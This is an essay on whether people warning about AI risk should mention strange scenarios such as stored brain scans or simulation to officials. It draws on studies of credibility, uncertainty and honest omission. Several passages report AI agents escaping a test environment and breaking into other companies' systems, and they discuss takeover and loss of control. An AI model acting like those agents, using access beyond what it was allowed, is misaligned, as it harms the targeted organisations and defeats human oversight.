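A written report lets officials compare rival views without meeting each side separately. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Bengio, is meant to do this for many governments. Lord Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, writes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that the 2026 edition warns of scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. He also quotes the UK's AI Security Institute on a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Both warnings describe a loss of human control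 without specifying how likely it is or what the AI systems would do next.

The report's cautious approach has drawn complaints. After Bengio announced an interim update in October 2025, Connor Leahy, who also campaigns against superintelligence, praised the effort but said it was disheartening that the update did not discuss superintelligence, existential risk or loss of control. CeSIA's head cites the omission as a case of experts censoring themselves. That may be right, but the interim update could also have had a narrower subject.

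*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) is a short booklet for US policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists. It preceded a longer report with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. On loss of control, it says "some analysts" think AI that improves itself could become vastly more capable than humans. Such systems "may not be controllable, and could pose risks at a global scale". The booklet gives no percentages and does not mention extinction.

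The booklet describes three camps in the disagreement about AI. One thinks AI is mostly hype, one expects superintelligence, and one regards AI as a powerful but normal technology that institutions will absorb over decades. The booklet does not estimate how many experts belong to each camp or which is most likely to be right. It suggests questions for officials to ask anyone who proposes a policy, such as what evidence would change that person's mind and whether it will arrive in time to act. These questions are a practical response to the problem Clark described, since officials can use them without first deciding which experts to believe.

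The booklet breaks a risk down into who might cause harm, what weaknesses they could exploit and how bad the consequences would be, using a cyberattack as its worked example. This framework fits a hostile state or a criminal gang well, but it is harder to apply to an AI with aims of its own, because nobody can yet describe those aims. The recommendations, including better testing and early-warning indicators, are meant to make sense whichever camp is right. That makes them easier to agree on, but someone who expects superintelligence soon would consider them far too weak.

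The booklet does not mention simulations, digital suffering or the fate of human minds after a takeover. However, its endnotes list *AI 2027* among the sources for the superintelligence view, and a congressional aide who follows that reference can read about robots that scan the brains of the dead. An endnote like this lets officials find the stranger material without asking them to deal with it first.

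### Whether officials should hear only about likely harms

Some critics think even the sober versions give officials too much speculation. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) argues that anyone who sincerely wants to anticipate harm should first work out which harms are most likely, because speculation is limited only by imagination. He points to biased automated decisions, a problem that is well documented and still not fixed.

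Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, also thinks that predictions of superintelligence are themselves harmful, because they encourage people to trust brittle systems with decisions the systems can't handle, and because they draw attention away from the companies that choose what AI does by suggesting that the machines will decide for themselves. He believes that lawmakers find talk of existential risk persuasive because decades of science fiction have prepared them for it. If so, a speaker can get undeserved attention by describing a strange scenario.

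In his experience, people in AI policy meetings who doubt superintelligence apologise for seeming sceptical. Soares describes almost the opposite, with people in policy embarrassed to say that superintelligence might kill us. Both can be right, because they attend different meetings, and each may mainly notice when people who agree with him stay silent.

The usual reply to Salvaggio is that officials should also consider how bad a harm would be. Suppose one danger has a 50 per cent chance of killing a million people and another has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion. The expected death toll is 500,000 for the first and 80 million for the second, so an official who heard only about the more likely danger would miss the more important one. Salvaggio could answer that nobody knows whether the second probability should be 1 per cent or one in a billion, and that at one in a billion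 the expected death toll is eight.

Soares dislikes this reply for another reason. He thinks people who consider the danger substantial do harm when they argue that it deserves attention even if the chance is tiny. A commenter added that most people hear such arguments regularly and have learned to ignore them. An adviser who puts the risk at 25 per cent should say so instead of relying on a tiny probability.

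Severity is also little help in deciding which strange scenarios to mention. Stored brain scans make an AI takeover stranger but hardly any worse, so an official who already knows about the takeover loses little by not hearing about them. But if dangers belong in briefings because they are severe, there should be a strong case for including s-risks, which are outcomes worse than extinction. Neither García Martínez nor the Federation of American Scientists mentions them.

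Salvaggio called the technology "hopelessly stupid" nine months before OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's computers. That description is harder to defend now. But the break-in is also an observed harm of the kind he wanted officials to hear about, so an adviser can describe it without speculating.

### Parliament in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote publicly that he thought there was a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that in the House of Commons that day, the leader of the Liberal Democrats asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about a report that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from the AI Security Institute. Burnham agreed that AI posed "risks to our national security" and added that it could also help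 to keep people safe. He did not repeat Hubinger's claim, though he was not necessarily avoiding it, since the question was about the withheld model.

Later that autumn Burnham went further before a committee of senior MPs. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he told them that the institute believed, without being certain, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it. He also said that AI systems that build better AI systems without human involvement had come a lot closer in recent months, a scenario that would have been strange for a prime minister to discuss a few years earlier. He gave no probability and spoke of "significant harm", whereas Hubinger had spoken of everyone dying.

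Researchers had been blunter with MPs before ControlAI's campaign began. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, told a Commons committee that superhuman AI "could kill everyone" (The Independent, *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told*). He explained the danger using the example of a dog that learns tricks for treats until it finds the treat cupboard and can help itself. An MP could follow this without knowing about nanotechnology, and could repeat it to a constituent.

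None of these exchanges, as reported, involved simulated worlds, trade with aliens or stored minds. The nearest thing to science fiction was a remark attributed to the US vice-president, JD Vance. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, which Miotti wrote that September for ControlAI's campaign, reports that Vance had told AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

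## Evidence on whether strange claims cost credibility

Advocates who disagree about how frankly to speak to officials have mostly argued from anecdotes. Scott Alexander described the wider dispute in his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that MIRI and the more cautious people in AI safety both believe what they say and don't want to change it for publicity, but that each side also happens to think its own style, blunt or moderate, is better publicity.

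Both camps can be sincerely mistaken, since it is convenient to believe that what you already want to say is also what works. Testing a prediction that could fail is a better way to find out which approach works.

### What the models predict

The idea of weirdness points, as usually stated, fits almost any outcome. If an audience stops listening when a speaker mentions brain scans, the speaker had run out of points, and if it keeps listening, the speaker must have had some left. Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, set out several more definite models in her essay "The economy of weirdness", and they lead to different predictions.

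If the budget is fixed, any odd claim should make listeners less willing to accept the speaker's main claim, even if the two are unrelated, and a good track record shouldn't help. Grace suggested this could happen because people give more weight to a view when someone they admire holds it, so each odd trait that makes a speaker less admirable also makes their support for everything else carry less weight.

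If credit can be earned, as Hollander proposed, the same remark about simulations should damage a newcomer's credibility more than a trusted colleague's. Hollander's 1958 article was theoretical, but he was responding to experiments by Dittes and Kelley, who had come to doubt that conformity and status are ever simply related, and he thought the evidence supported them. One effective altruist, replying to Wildeford's post, added that people can earn credit by being odd and right. After Elon Musk's electric cars and reusable rockets succeeded, people were more willing to believe in his next strange plan.

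Grace thought most causes and political views work differently, because they divide an audience. Someone who wants to abolish the minimum wage will please some listeners and repel others. If they then support other free-market policies, they will mostly please and annoy the same people, so the later claims lose them less support than the first did.

How many listeners a speaker loses by making two strange claims depends on the overlap between the people each claim repels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim about simulations and a claim about brain scans would each drive away 30 out of 100 listeners if made alone.

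| Overlap between the people each claim repels | Listeners left after both claims | Listeners lost to the second claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 |
| What chance would produce | 49 | 21 |
| Complete | 70 | 0 |

If everyone put off by talk of brain scans is also put off by talk of simulations, a speaker who has already mentioned simulations loses no additional listeners by mentioning brain scans. An experimenter could measure this overlap by asking the same people how they react to each claim, but not from the average reactions alone.

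Whether it is worth dividing an audience also depends on what the speaker needs. Grace pointed out that you should avoid it if you only need people to think you are basically all right. But if you want someone to fund an unusual research organisation, you need a few people to like you very much and can risk putting off the rest. She also noted that a member's interests can differ from the organisation's. Someone who cares about whales and bad haircuts might do best by promoting both, but a whale charity would much prefer its members to stick to whales. A communications manager like Duleba therefore has more reason to avoid side topics than a researcher who speaks only for themselves.

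Two of Grace's other observations suggest that a speaker can sometimes avoid losing credibility. Oddness often hurts credibility because of what it suggests about a person. A torn shirt at a job interview suggests that the candidate doesn't know how to dress, unless the candidate explains that it caught on a shrub on the way in. Similarly, a speaker who says "I know how this sounds" shows that they understand ordinary standards. Grace also observes that some odd views make more sense together. Cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death, seems much less ambitious if the speaker also mentions the possibility of copying a mind onto a computer. A second strange claim could then make the first more credible, which a fixed budget rules out.

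Grace did not claim to know which model is right, but she suspected that many people should be fairly odd in general instead of saving all their oddness for one issue.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an adviser briefs 100 legislative aides on AI takeover. If she doesn't mention stored brain scans, 60 of them take the warning seriously. If she does, 12 of those 60 decide she is a crank, but her candour wins over 3 of the other 40, leaving 51, a net loss of 9. The scans matter to the work of only 5 of the 51, perhaps because they are drafting a law on who may own a copy of a person's mind.

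Let $L$ be the net number of listeners she loses and $G$ the number who learn something that matters to them. Let $v$ be the value of informing one of those people, measured against the value of persuading one more listener to take the main warning seriously. Mentioning the scenario does more good than harm if

$$G v > L$$

Here $5v$ must exceed 9, so $v$ must exceed 1.8. The adviser would have to think that telling one aide about brain scans does nearly twice as much good as persuading one more aide to take AI takeover seriously, which is implausible for most legislation.

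Now suppose she gives the same talk to 100 AI researchers. Most have heard of the idea, so she loses only one of them, and 30 find it relevant to their work. She should mention the idea if $v$ is greater than about 0.03.

Arguments about weirdness points usually concern only $L$. But when Sotala said that most reasonable people would not care about Greenblatt's distinction, his claim was about $G$. The possibility of many survivors is a better candidate for inclusion than brain scans, partly because it sounds less bizarre, so $L$ is probably smaller, and it matters to more listeners, so $G$ is larger. The calculation leaves out any duty to tell listeners what one believes.

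### Whether radicals harm their moderate allies

A strange claim could also damage other people's credibility. Greenblatt warned that MIRI's allies might have to distance themselves from it, and Amodei blamed people who made sensational claims for turning politicians against the whole subject. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested a more general version of this fear in two online experiments with 2,772 participants.

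In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about an animal-rights group and then about a moderate one called People Against Cruelty to Animals. Everyone read the same description of the moderate group, but the first group's aims and tactics varied independently. It wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals, and its activists either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over meat trucks. A second experiment, with 1,656 people, used climate groups. The radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics included throwing stones at the cars of oil company employees.

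Radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and from 69 to 73 on a hundred-point scale in the second, apparently because the moderates looked less extreme by comparison. Radical aims had no detectable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, but they reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal-rights experiment, support for that group averaged 4.46 when its aim was moderate and 2.53 when it was radical, a larger drop than radical tactics caused.

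A strange belief about AI is more like a radical aim than a tactic such as throwing stones. If the results carry over, MIRI's message that everyone will die might reduce its support among people who find the message extreme, but should neither help nor hurt the moderate organisations. This is some evidence against both guilt by association and the hope that outlandish warnings will make milder ones look sensible.

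These results may not carry over fully. Participants read about both groups within a few minutes, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledged may exaggerate the contrast between them. In real politics, opponents try to persuade the public that the moderates and the radicals are the same people. Also, ending fossil fuel use within a year is an extreme demand but not a bizarre one. A reader may think the activists are reckless, but someone who hears about aliens buying brain scans may wonder whether the speaker has lost touch with reality.

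### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A speaker who raises a strange scenario usually has to admit not knowing how likely it is. Many experts fear that such admissions make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website.

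In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. Some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Trust in the number averaged 4.52 among people who saw only the estimate and 4.31 among those who also saw the range, a difference small enough to be chance. It averaged 3.51 among those who were told of the uncertainty in words.

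Across the four online experiments, the sentence lowered trust in the number by about 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's ratings typically vary), but lowered trust in the source by only 0.21. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted immigration statistics, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

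In the BBC experiment, readers of a real article in October 2019 saw the unemployment rate in one of three forms: 3.9 per cent, "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate with a range from 3.7 to 4.1 per cent. Of the 1,531 people who answered questions afterwards, those who had seen the range thought the figure less certain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as the others did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results from an experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

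These results favour saying "between 5 and 40 per cent" over saying "it's very uncertain". In his notes, Greenblatt gives numbers for deaths after a takeover, but says only in words that the simulation question complicates them a great deal. If his readers respond like the participants in these experiments, that remark will reduce their trust in his numbers more than their trust in him.

But official statistics are an easy case, because a government office can count unemployed people by a known method and estimate how far the count might be off. A range for the chance that an AI would keep brain scans only describes somebody's judgement. Van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about the past and present. They distinguish it from uncertainty about the future, which earlier research suggests people dislike when making decisions.

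### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Salvaggio objected that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. If people have a limited supply of concern, reading about extinction should make them worry less about biased AI decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain.

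The researchers took real news headlines with their opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read five of these about catastrophic risks, another five about present harms, and a third five about benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how serious they would be.

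The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had read. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this result, and showed a small difference in the opposite direction.

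Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop of 0.42 points narrowly missed the threshold, so this single result is weak evidence of distraction.

Concern therefore doesn't seem to work like a fixed budget, at least over the few minutes of an experiment. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, points out that funding and officials' time might still be limited, despite the experimental results. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. The experiments also measured worry about AI rather than trust in a speaker, and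 the texts, written in the style of a respected newspaper, had no named author whose reputation could suffer.

### Whether extinction moves people to act

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children instead of extinction. They work in campaigning, think the extinction risk is real, and want stronger regulation.

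An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked which was the most compelling reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and which was the least. On average, a person saw each message about three times.

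Messages about jobs ranked first, messages about children also did well, and messages about extinction ranked last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

This method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. The survey also didn't ask anyone to sign or send anything, so it didn't measure whether the messages led to action. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one can greatly affect the theme's rank. The mental health theme would have ranked in the middle without a message about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real. Wording may also have lowered the rank of the extinction messages, though the result held across most groups.

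Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay most attention to what they can relate to their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which changed public opinion about nuclear war even though hardly any viewers had lived through a nuclear attack. They reply that people at the time still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may be right, but they added this explanation to account for one exception, so it needs to be tested separately.

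Their advice conflicts with Alexander's observation, since they recommend talking about something other than what worries them most. However, they favoured jobs and relationships as themes before they tested the messages, because of an earlier survey in five countries, and they presented the test as confirmation.

The ranking is compatible with ControlAI's success in getting lawmakers to acknowledge the risk of extinction. A mass movement needs a message that appeals to millions of people, whereas ControlAI needed about a hundred parliamentarians. A message that doesn't appeal to most people can still be the right one for someone who needs only a few strong supporters, as Grace's model of a divided audience implies.

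### Testing a stranger claim

None of these experiments tests an exotic scenario. Hoes and Gilardi studied catastrophe or extinction in general, as did Trippenbach and colleagues, and the others studied radical politics and official statistics. So they do not show whether speakers lose trust, or how much, when they mention stored minds, alien buyers or a simulated world.

It would not be hard to find out. Researchers could give people the same briefing on AI takeover in three versions. One would leave out brain scans, another would mention them in a single dry sentence, and another would spend a paragraph on them. The researchers would then ask how far people trusted the speaker and believed the main warning. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

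$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. This gives the experiment about an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference of that size. For a difference of 0.2, close to the effect of the uncertainty sentence on trust in the source, each group would need about 400 people. Three groups would need 1,200, a ninth of the number that Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

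Another group could read the version without brain scans and then learn that the speaker had thought them quite likely and left them out. This would measure how much credibility speakers lose when they are caught omitting something, which advice about weirdness points seldom considers. The basilisk has been an embarrassment for more than a decade, but nobody can tell how much of that is due to the idea and how much to hiding it. A further group could read about both brain scans and simulations, to test whether the second claim reduces credibility as much as the first.

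### How the strange becomes ordinary

Any such result would also go out of date, because ideas about what is strange change. In 2014, Wildeford suggested that 80,000 Hours say little about AI risk. He cited Joseph Overton's theory that a policy moves from unthinkable to radical, acceptable, sensible and popular, until governments adopt it. By 2026, 80,000 Hours was making popular videos about AI risk.

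The change was uneven. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the idea that AI might threaten humanity's existence came up in 2023 at the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament. The same year, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The *Washington Post* traced the worry to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture" and quoted critics who thought it sounded more like religion than research. A speaker that year might have found the subject respectable in some meetings and embarrassing in others.

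In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that had been set up wrongly.

These events should make some warnings easier to believe, not just more familiar. In his review, Alexander suggested that people resist a claim that would change everything if true, is not obviously true, and would be inconvenient to act on. He admitted to treating warnings about falling sperm counts this way. He thought the habit had saved people from overreacting to many disasters that never came. When governments did act on fears of overpopulation, they forcibly sterilised millions of people. But the same habit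 led commentators to play down COVID-19 while it was still confined to China.

If Alexander is right, some of the lost credibility that people blame on strangeness actually comes from asking for a great deal on uncertain evidence. MIRI's demand for a halt would then put off more listeners than a passing mention of brain scans, which doesn't require them to do anything. The break-ins are evidence that AI systems can get out of control, but they have no bearing on whether an AI would keep copies of human minds or find anyone to buy them.

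Hoes and Gilardi finished their experiments in June 2024, and Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages in October 2025, so both studies predate the break-ins. People might rank a warning about extinction higher today.

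## When leaving a scenario out is honest

An experiment could show how much trust a speaker loses by mentioning brain scans, but not whether the speaker can honestly leave them out. That depends on when an omission counts as deception.

### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

Roughly, the philosopher Jennifer Saul counts a statement as a lie if the speaker believes it is false and makes it in a setting where listeners may take the speaker at their word. An actor on stage therefore doesn't lie. Misleading someone means leading them to believe something false, which a speaker can do with true statements.

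In her 2012 book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, Saul argues that misleading is not in itself better than lying, though many people think it is. In one of her examples, a dying woman asks how her son is. You saw him yesterday, when he was well, but you know he has since been killed. Saying "He was well when I saw him yesterday" hardly seems more honourable than saying "He is well."

Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Bill Clinton, who said "there is not a sexual relationship" when asked about Monica Lewinsky in 1998. The statement was true because the relationship had ended months earlier.

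Rogers and colleagues also imagine a recruiter who has interviewed ten people and found only Claire good enough for the job. Telling Claire that three others could do it just as well would be a lie. Mentioning that more than 100 people applied and that the ten interviewed had the strongest credentials would be paltering. If Claire remarks that there must be plenty of other good candidates and the recruiter says nothing, they call it lying by omission, because the recruiter lets a false belief stand.

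Someone warning about AI can mislead people with true statements too. Suppose an adviser mainly fears an AI takeover but tells a senator only that terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen. The senator will probably assume this is the adviser's main worry. A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy thought many US policymakers had heard they should fear AI because of biological weapons, but had never heard a clear argument about takeover.

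Rogers and colleagues studied paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, in two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation. According to Time, more than 1,750 people took part, and in one study over half of the executives at Harvard Business School admitted to paltering. Many negotiators preferred it to lying outright. Those who paltered tended to get more out of a deal than people who told the truth, but they risked ending up with no deal and damaged their reputations if the other side found out. They defended themselves by saying that every word was true, while the people they had deceived cared about the false impression and judged them about as harshly as liars. Paltering seemed especially unethical when it answered a direct question.

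Listeners may judge a campaigner more kindly than a negotiator, who is trying to take money from the other side. But speakers and listeners probably still judge the speaker's conduct differently, because listeners know what they came to believe but not how carefully the speaker chose the words.

Silence can also mislead, but only when the audience expects the speaker to mention what was left out. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the example of a teacher who writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and praises only the student's English and attendance. Readers conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, because they would expect the teacher to mention it if the student were good, but they conclude nothing about whether the student can swim. Similarly, a lawmaker who hears nothing about simulations learns nothing about the adviser's view of them. But a lawmaker who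 hears about a disaster will expect the adviser to say so if half of humanity would probably survive, so leaving that out would mislead.

Scholars disagree about when leaving something out is deceptive. The researchers Huppert and Levine, according to the business school magazine Chicago Booth, define dishonesty as communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs, which can include dodging a question. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, quoted in the essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, hold that failing to reveal the whole truth is not always deception. That seems right, but they also say that a predator that imitates its prey's mating signal isn't deceiving anyone, so their definition is too lenient to be much use here.

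### Why every speaker has to select

Leaving out something relevant isn't always deceitful, because no briefing can cover everything relevant. An adviser speaking nonstop for 45 minutes at 150 words a minute would say about 6,750 words, a third of the length of Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI. In practice, the adviser says much less because the lawmaker asks questions.

Whether leaving a scenario out is honest depends on how the speaker chooses what to omit. Some LessWrong members use the onion test, which allows a speaker to leave something out only if listeners wouldn't be surprised to find it missing. One participant in the MIRI discussion thought this was too weak, because a clever arguer can pass the test and say nothing false, yet choose every fact to lead the audience to a fixed conclusion. The participant wanted speakers to intend to inform people, by giving them information they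 can combine with their own knowledge to make better decisions.

An adviser who wants to inform people and one who wants votes might give the same talk most of the time. Their talks will differ when they learn something that weakens their case. If a new study suggested that most people would survive an AI takeover, only the adviser who wanted to inform would add it to the briefing.

### Saying everything that matters

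In 2023, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, set a much stricter standard. Leahy and Alfour had met many people who privately wanted AI development to stop but thought this was politically impossible. In public, these people argued for milder measures, because they feared that an extreme demand would make listeners dismiss the mild ones too. They avoided outright falsehoods, but Leahy and Alfour still called it lying, because they thought anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably leaves others with a false one is lying, whatever their intentions.

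On Saul's definition, these people misled others but did not lie. If she is right that misleading is no better than lying, the distinction doesn't excuse them. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up to the essay, describes a critic who argued that omitting something is not lying, because witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth. The critic may be right about what counts as a lie, but courts ask for the whole truth because a witness can deceive a jury by leaving things out.

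Leahy and Gabe's best argument is that people who keep quiet about their views protect their own standing but harm those who speak up, by making them look more extreme. When Leahy and Gabe asked politicians and investors to support a halt, they kept hearing that most of the AI safety community disagreed and thought there was an acceptable way to continue. Many of its members were then endorsing responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises to add safeguards or pause if its models become too dangerous. Leahy and Gabe believed that many of these people privately thought all progress towards human-level AI should stop. Leahy and Gabe accepted that honesty would reduce a speaker's influence at first, but thought that a community whose members all spoke openly could achieve much more.

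Leahy and Gabe's accusation relies on knowing what other people privately believe. They singled out Paul Christiano, who replied that he had never hidden his views and had often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk. Another commenter said that many of those criticised thought measures short of a pause could bring the risk below 10 per cent, and that working out which kind of pause would help was a hard technical problem. If so, some of them stayed silent because they disagreed with Leahy and Gabe, not out of cowardice.

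Commenters also asked Leahy and Gabe to be more open themselves. One, a colleague of Christiano's, asked them to disclose any connection to Control AI, a group that was running ads against responsible scaling policies without saying who was behind the campaign. The group's website later named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as the campaign's director. Another commenter defended anonymous political speech because people may have good reason to fear retaliation, but a lawmaker judging a campaign would still want to know who was running it.

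Leahy and Gabe asked people to state their beliefs about "grave matters", not everything they think possible. Under this rule, a speaker who seriously expects the simulators to end our world would have to say so, however odd it sounds. The rule is less helpful to someone who thinks a strange scenario has a 3 per cent chance of happening, because Leahy and Gabe do not say how confident a speaker must be for silence to count as a lie.

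MIRI takes a similar but milder position. Its January 2024 strategy update says that candid communication "tends to be a good default". A reader worried that nobody would believe MIRI's other warnings if it kept saying that alignment is extremely hard and the field then seemed to make progress. Someone replied that MIRI should say what it thinks anyway, and that if it turned out to be wrong, people ought to trust it less on other subjects. This is a good argument against hiding strange beliefs to protect one's credibility. Listeners need to know what a speaker has got wrong to decide how far to trust the rest, and they can't learn that if the speaker mentions only safe claims.

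### Choosing words by the belief they leave

Saying exactly what you believe can also leave people with false beliefs. Two people argued about this in 2022 in the comments on Ines's Effective Altruism Forum post, *EA can sound less weird, if we want it to*. They compared two ways of introducing AI risk to a newcomer. One was to say that AI might be hard to control, so some experts think it could be really dangerous. The other was to say that AI will kill us all.

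The milder sentence can mislead, because hardly anyone who hears it will realise that the speaker is talking about everyone dying. But one of the two argued that the blunt sentence also misleads if nobody explains it. Newcomers will picture the nearest example they know, probably walking robots from a film, and assume that the speaker has no good reason for such an extraordinary claim. The commenter thought these impressions would last longer because the blunt sentence is so memorable, and preferred to leave a newcomer with a vague idea rather than a vivid false one.

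On this view, a speaker should consider what the listener will believe afterwards, as well as whether the sentence matches the speaker's own opinion. This is a reason to explain, as ControlAI does, how AI systems work before describing how one could escape human control. It is also a reason to be careful about mentioning brain scans, because a lawmaker who hears one sentence about them may conclude that the speaker expects people to live on happily inside a computer.

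The other commenter feared that people who followed this advice would settle for true but vague statements and not notice when they were misleading anyone. The first commenter partly agreed, and replaced "be less weird" with advice to be as accurate as possible in language the listener can understand. This is better advice, because a speaker who is trying to be accurate should go beyond "really dangerous" once the listener is ready to hear more.

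### Schneider's double bind

Climate scientists had faced the same choice decades earlier. Stephen Schneider described it to *Discover* magazine in 1989, in a statement that opponents misquoted for years. Schneider (1996) reprinted it in full in a newsletter for physicists.

He had said that scientists are bound to tell the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat, but are also human beings who want to prevent a disastrous change in the climate. That takes public support, which takes media coverage, so "we have to offer up scary scenarios" and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could resolve. He said each scientist has to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

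Critics usually quoted Schneider without his last sentence, as proof that he favoured exaggeration. The economist Julian Simon went further and attributed to him a sentence he had never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Simon told the newsletter's editor about the mistake only after the issue had gone to press. Critics who quoted Schneider's real words without the ending said nothing false about him, but they were paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

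Schneider wrote that he had been complaining about a news industry that gives nobody enough time to explain the caveats or describe all the plausible dangers. His critics had some excuse, though, because he did say that scientists "have to" play down their doubts, and hoping to be both honest and effective is no guide to what to do when they can't be both.

His practical suggestions are more useful. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. For instance, an adviser could compare building superintelligence to boarding a plane that some of its engineers, but not all, expect to crash. He also recommended writing at several lengths, from newspaper editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats. He wanted scientists to say which of their probabilities were subjective, and to explain that science can address what could happen and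 how likely it is, but that deciding what to do is a matter of values.

MIRI planned something similar in 2024, with a short book for the public and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out. Bensinger also said he felt obliged to mention regularly in public that he cares about the far future as well as about people alive today, even if he left that out of a 60-second pitch.

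Schneider worried that leaving out doubts makes a danger look more certain than it is. Leaving out strange scenarios can mislead in either direction. A takeover looks worse than the speaker expects if they don't mention that some people might survive, and the future looks better than they expect if they don't mention astronomical suffering.

### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions that a speaker can ask before leaving a strange scenario out:

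1. Would it change what the listener decides?
2. Would the listener feel misled on learning that the speaker had left it out?
3. Will the speaker answer truthfully if someone asks about it?
4. Has the speaker said somewhere public that they leave it out?

A speaker should mention a scenario, if only in a sentence, when it would change the decision or when the listener would feel misled without it. Otherwise the speaker may leave it out, as long as they say they have left something out and will answer questions about it.

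Leaving out a scenario can change someone's decision without making them feel misled, or the reverse. An official who funds a physics experiment might not feel misled if nobody mentioned simulators, because they never expected to hear about them, but might still have refused to fund it after reading Greene's warning. And an MP who backs a ban on superintelligence might have backed it even if their adviser had predicted survivors, but would be angry to find out on local radio that the adviser expected survivors after saying "everyone dies".

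Answering questions is not enough without disclosure, because people can't ask about something they have never heard of. Rogers and colleagues cite an experiment in which people sold a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who asked no direct question never learned about the fault. A public page about strange scenarios would at least let lawmakers or their staff find out what to ask.

If describing a scenario might be dangerous, the speaker can decline to give details, but should say that they are declining and roughly why. Greenblatt did something like this in the parenthesis about simulation, though for a different reason.

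### The six cases compared

People in all six cases left something out, but for different reasons and with different results.

| Case | Who decided | What they left out | Reason they gave | Disclosure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's basilisk | Yudkowsky | All discussion of the argument | It could harm readers and could not help them | People knew of the ban, but he deleted comments without notice | The argument became famous, and critics assumed he believed it |
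| Simulation shutdown | Pamlin and Armstrong | Shutdown, in a list of 12 risks | None | None | No known dispute |
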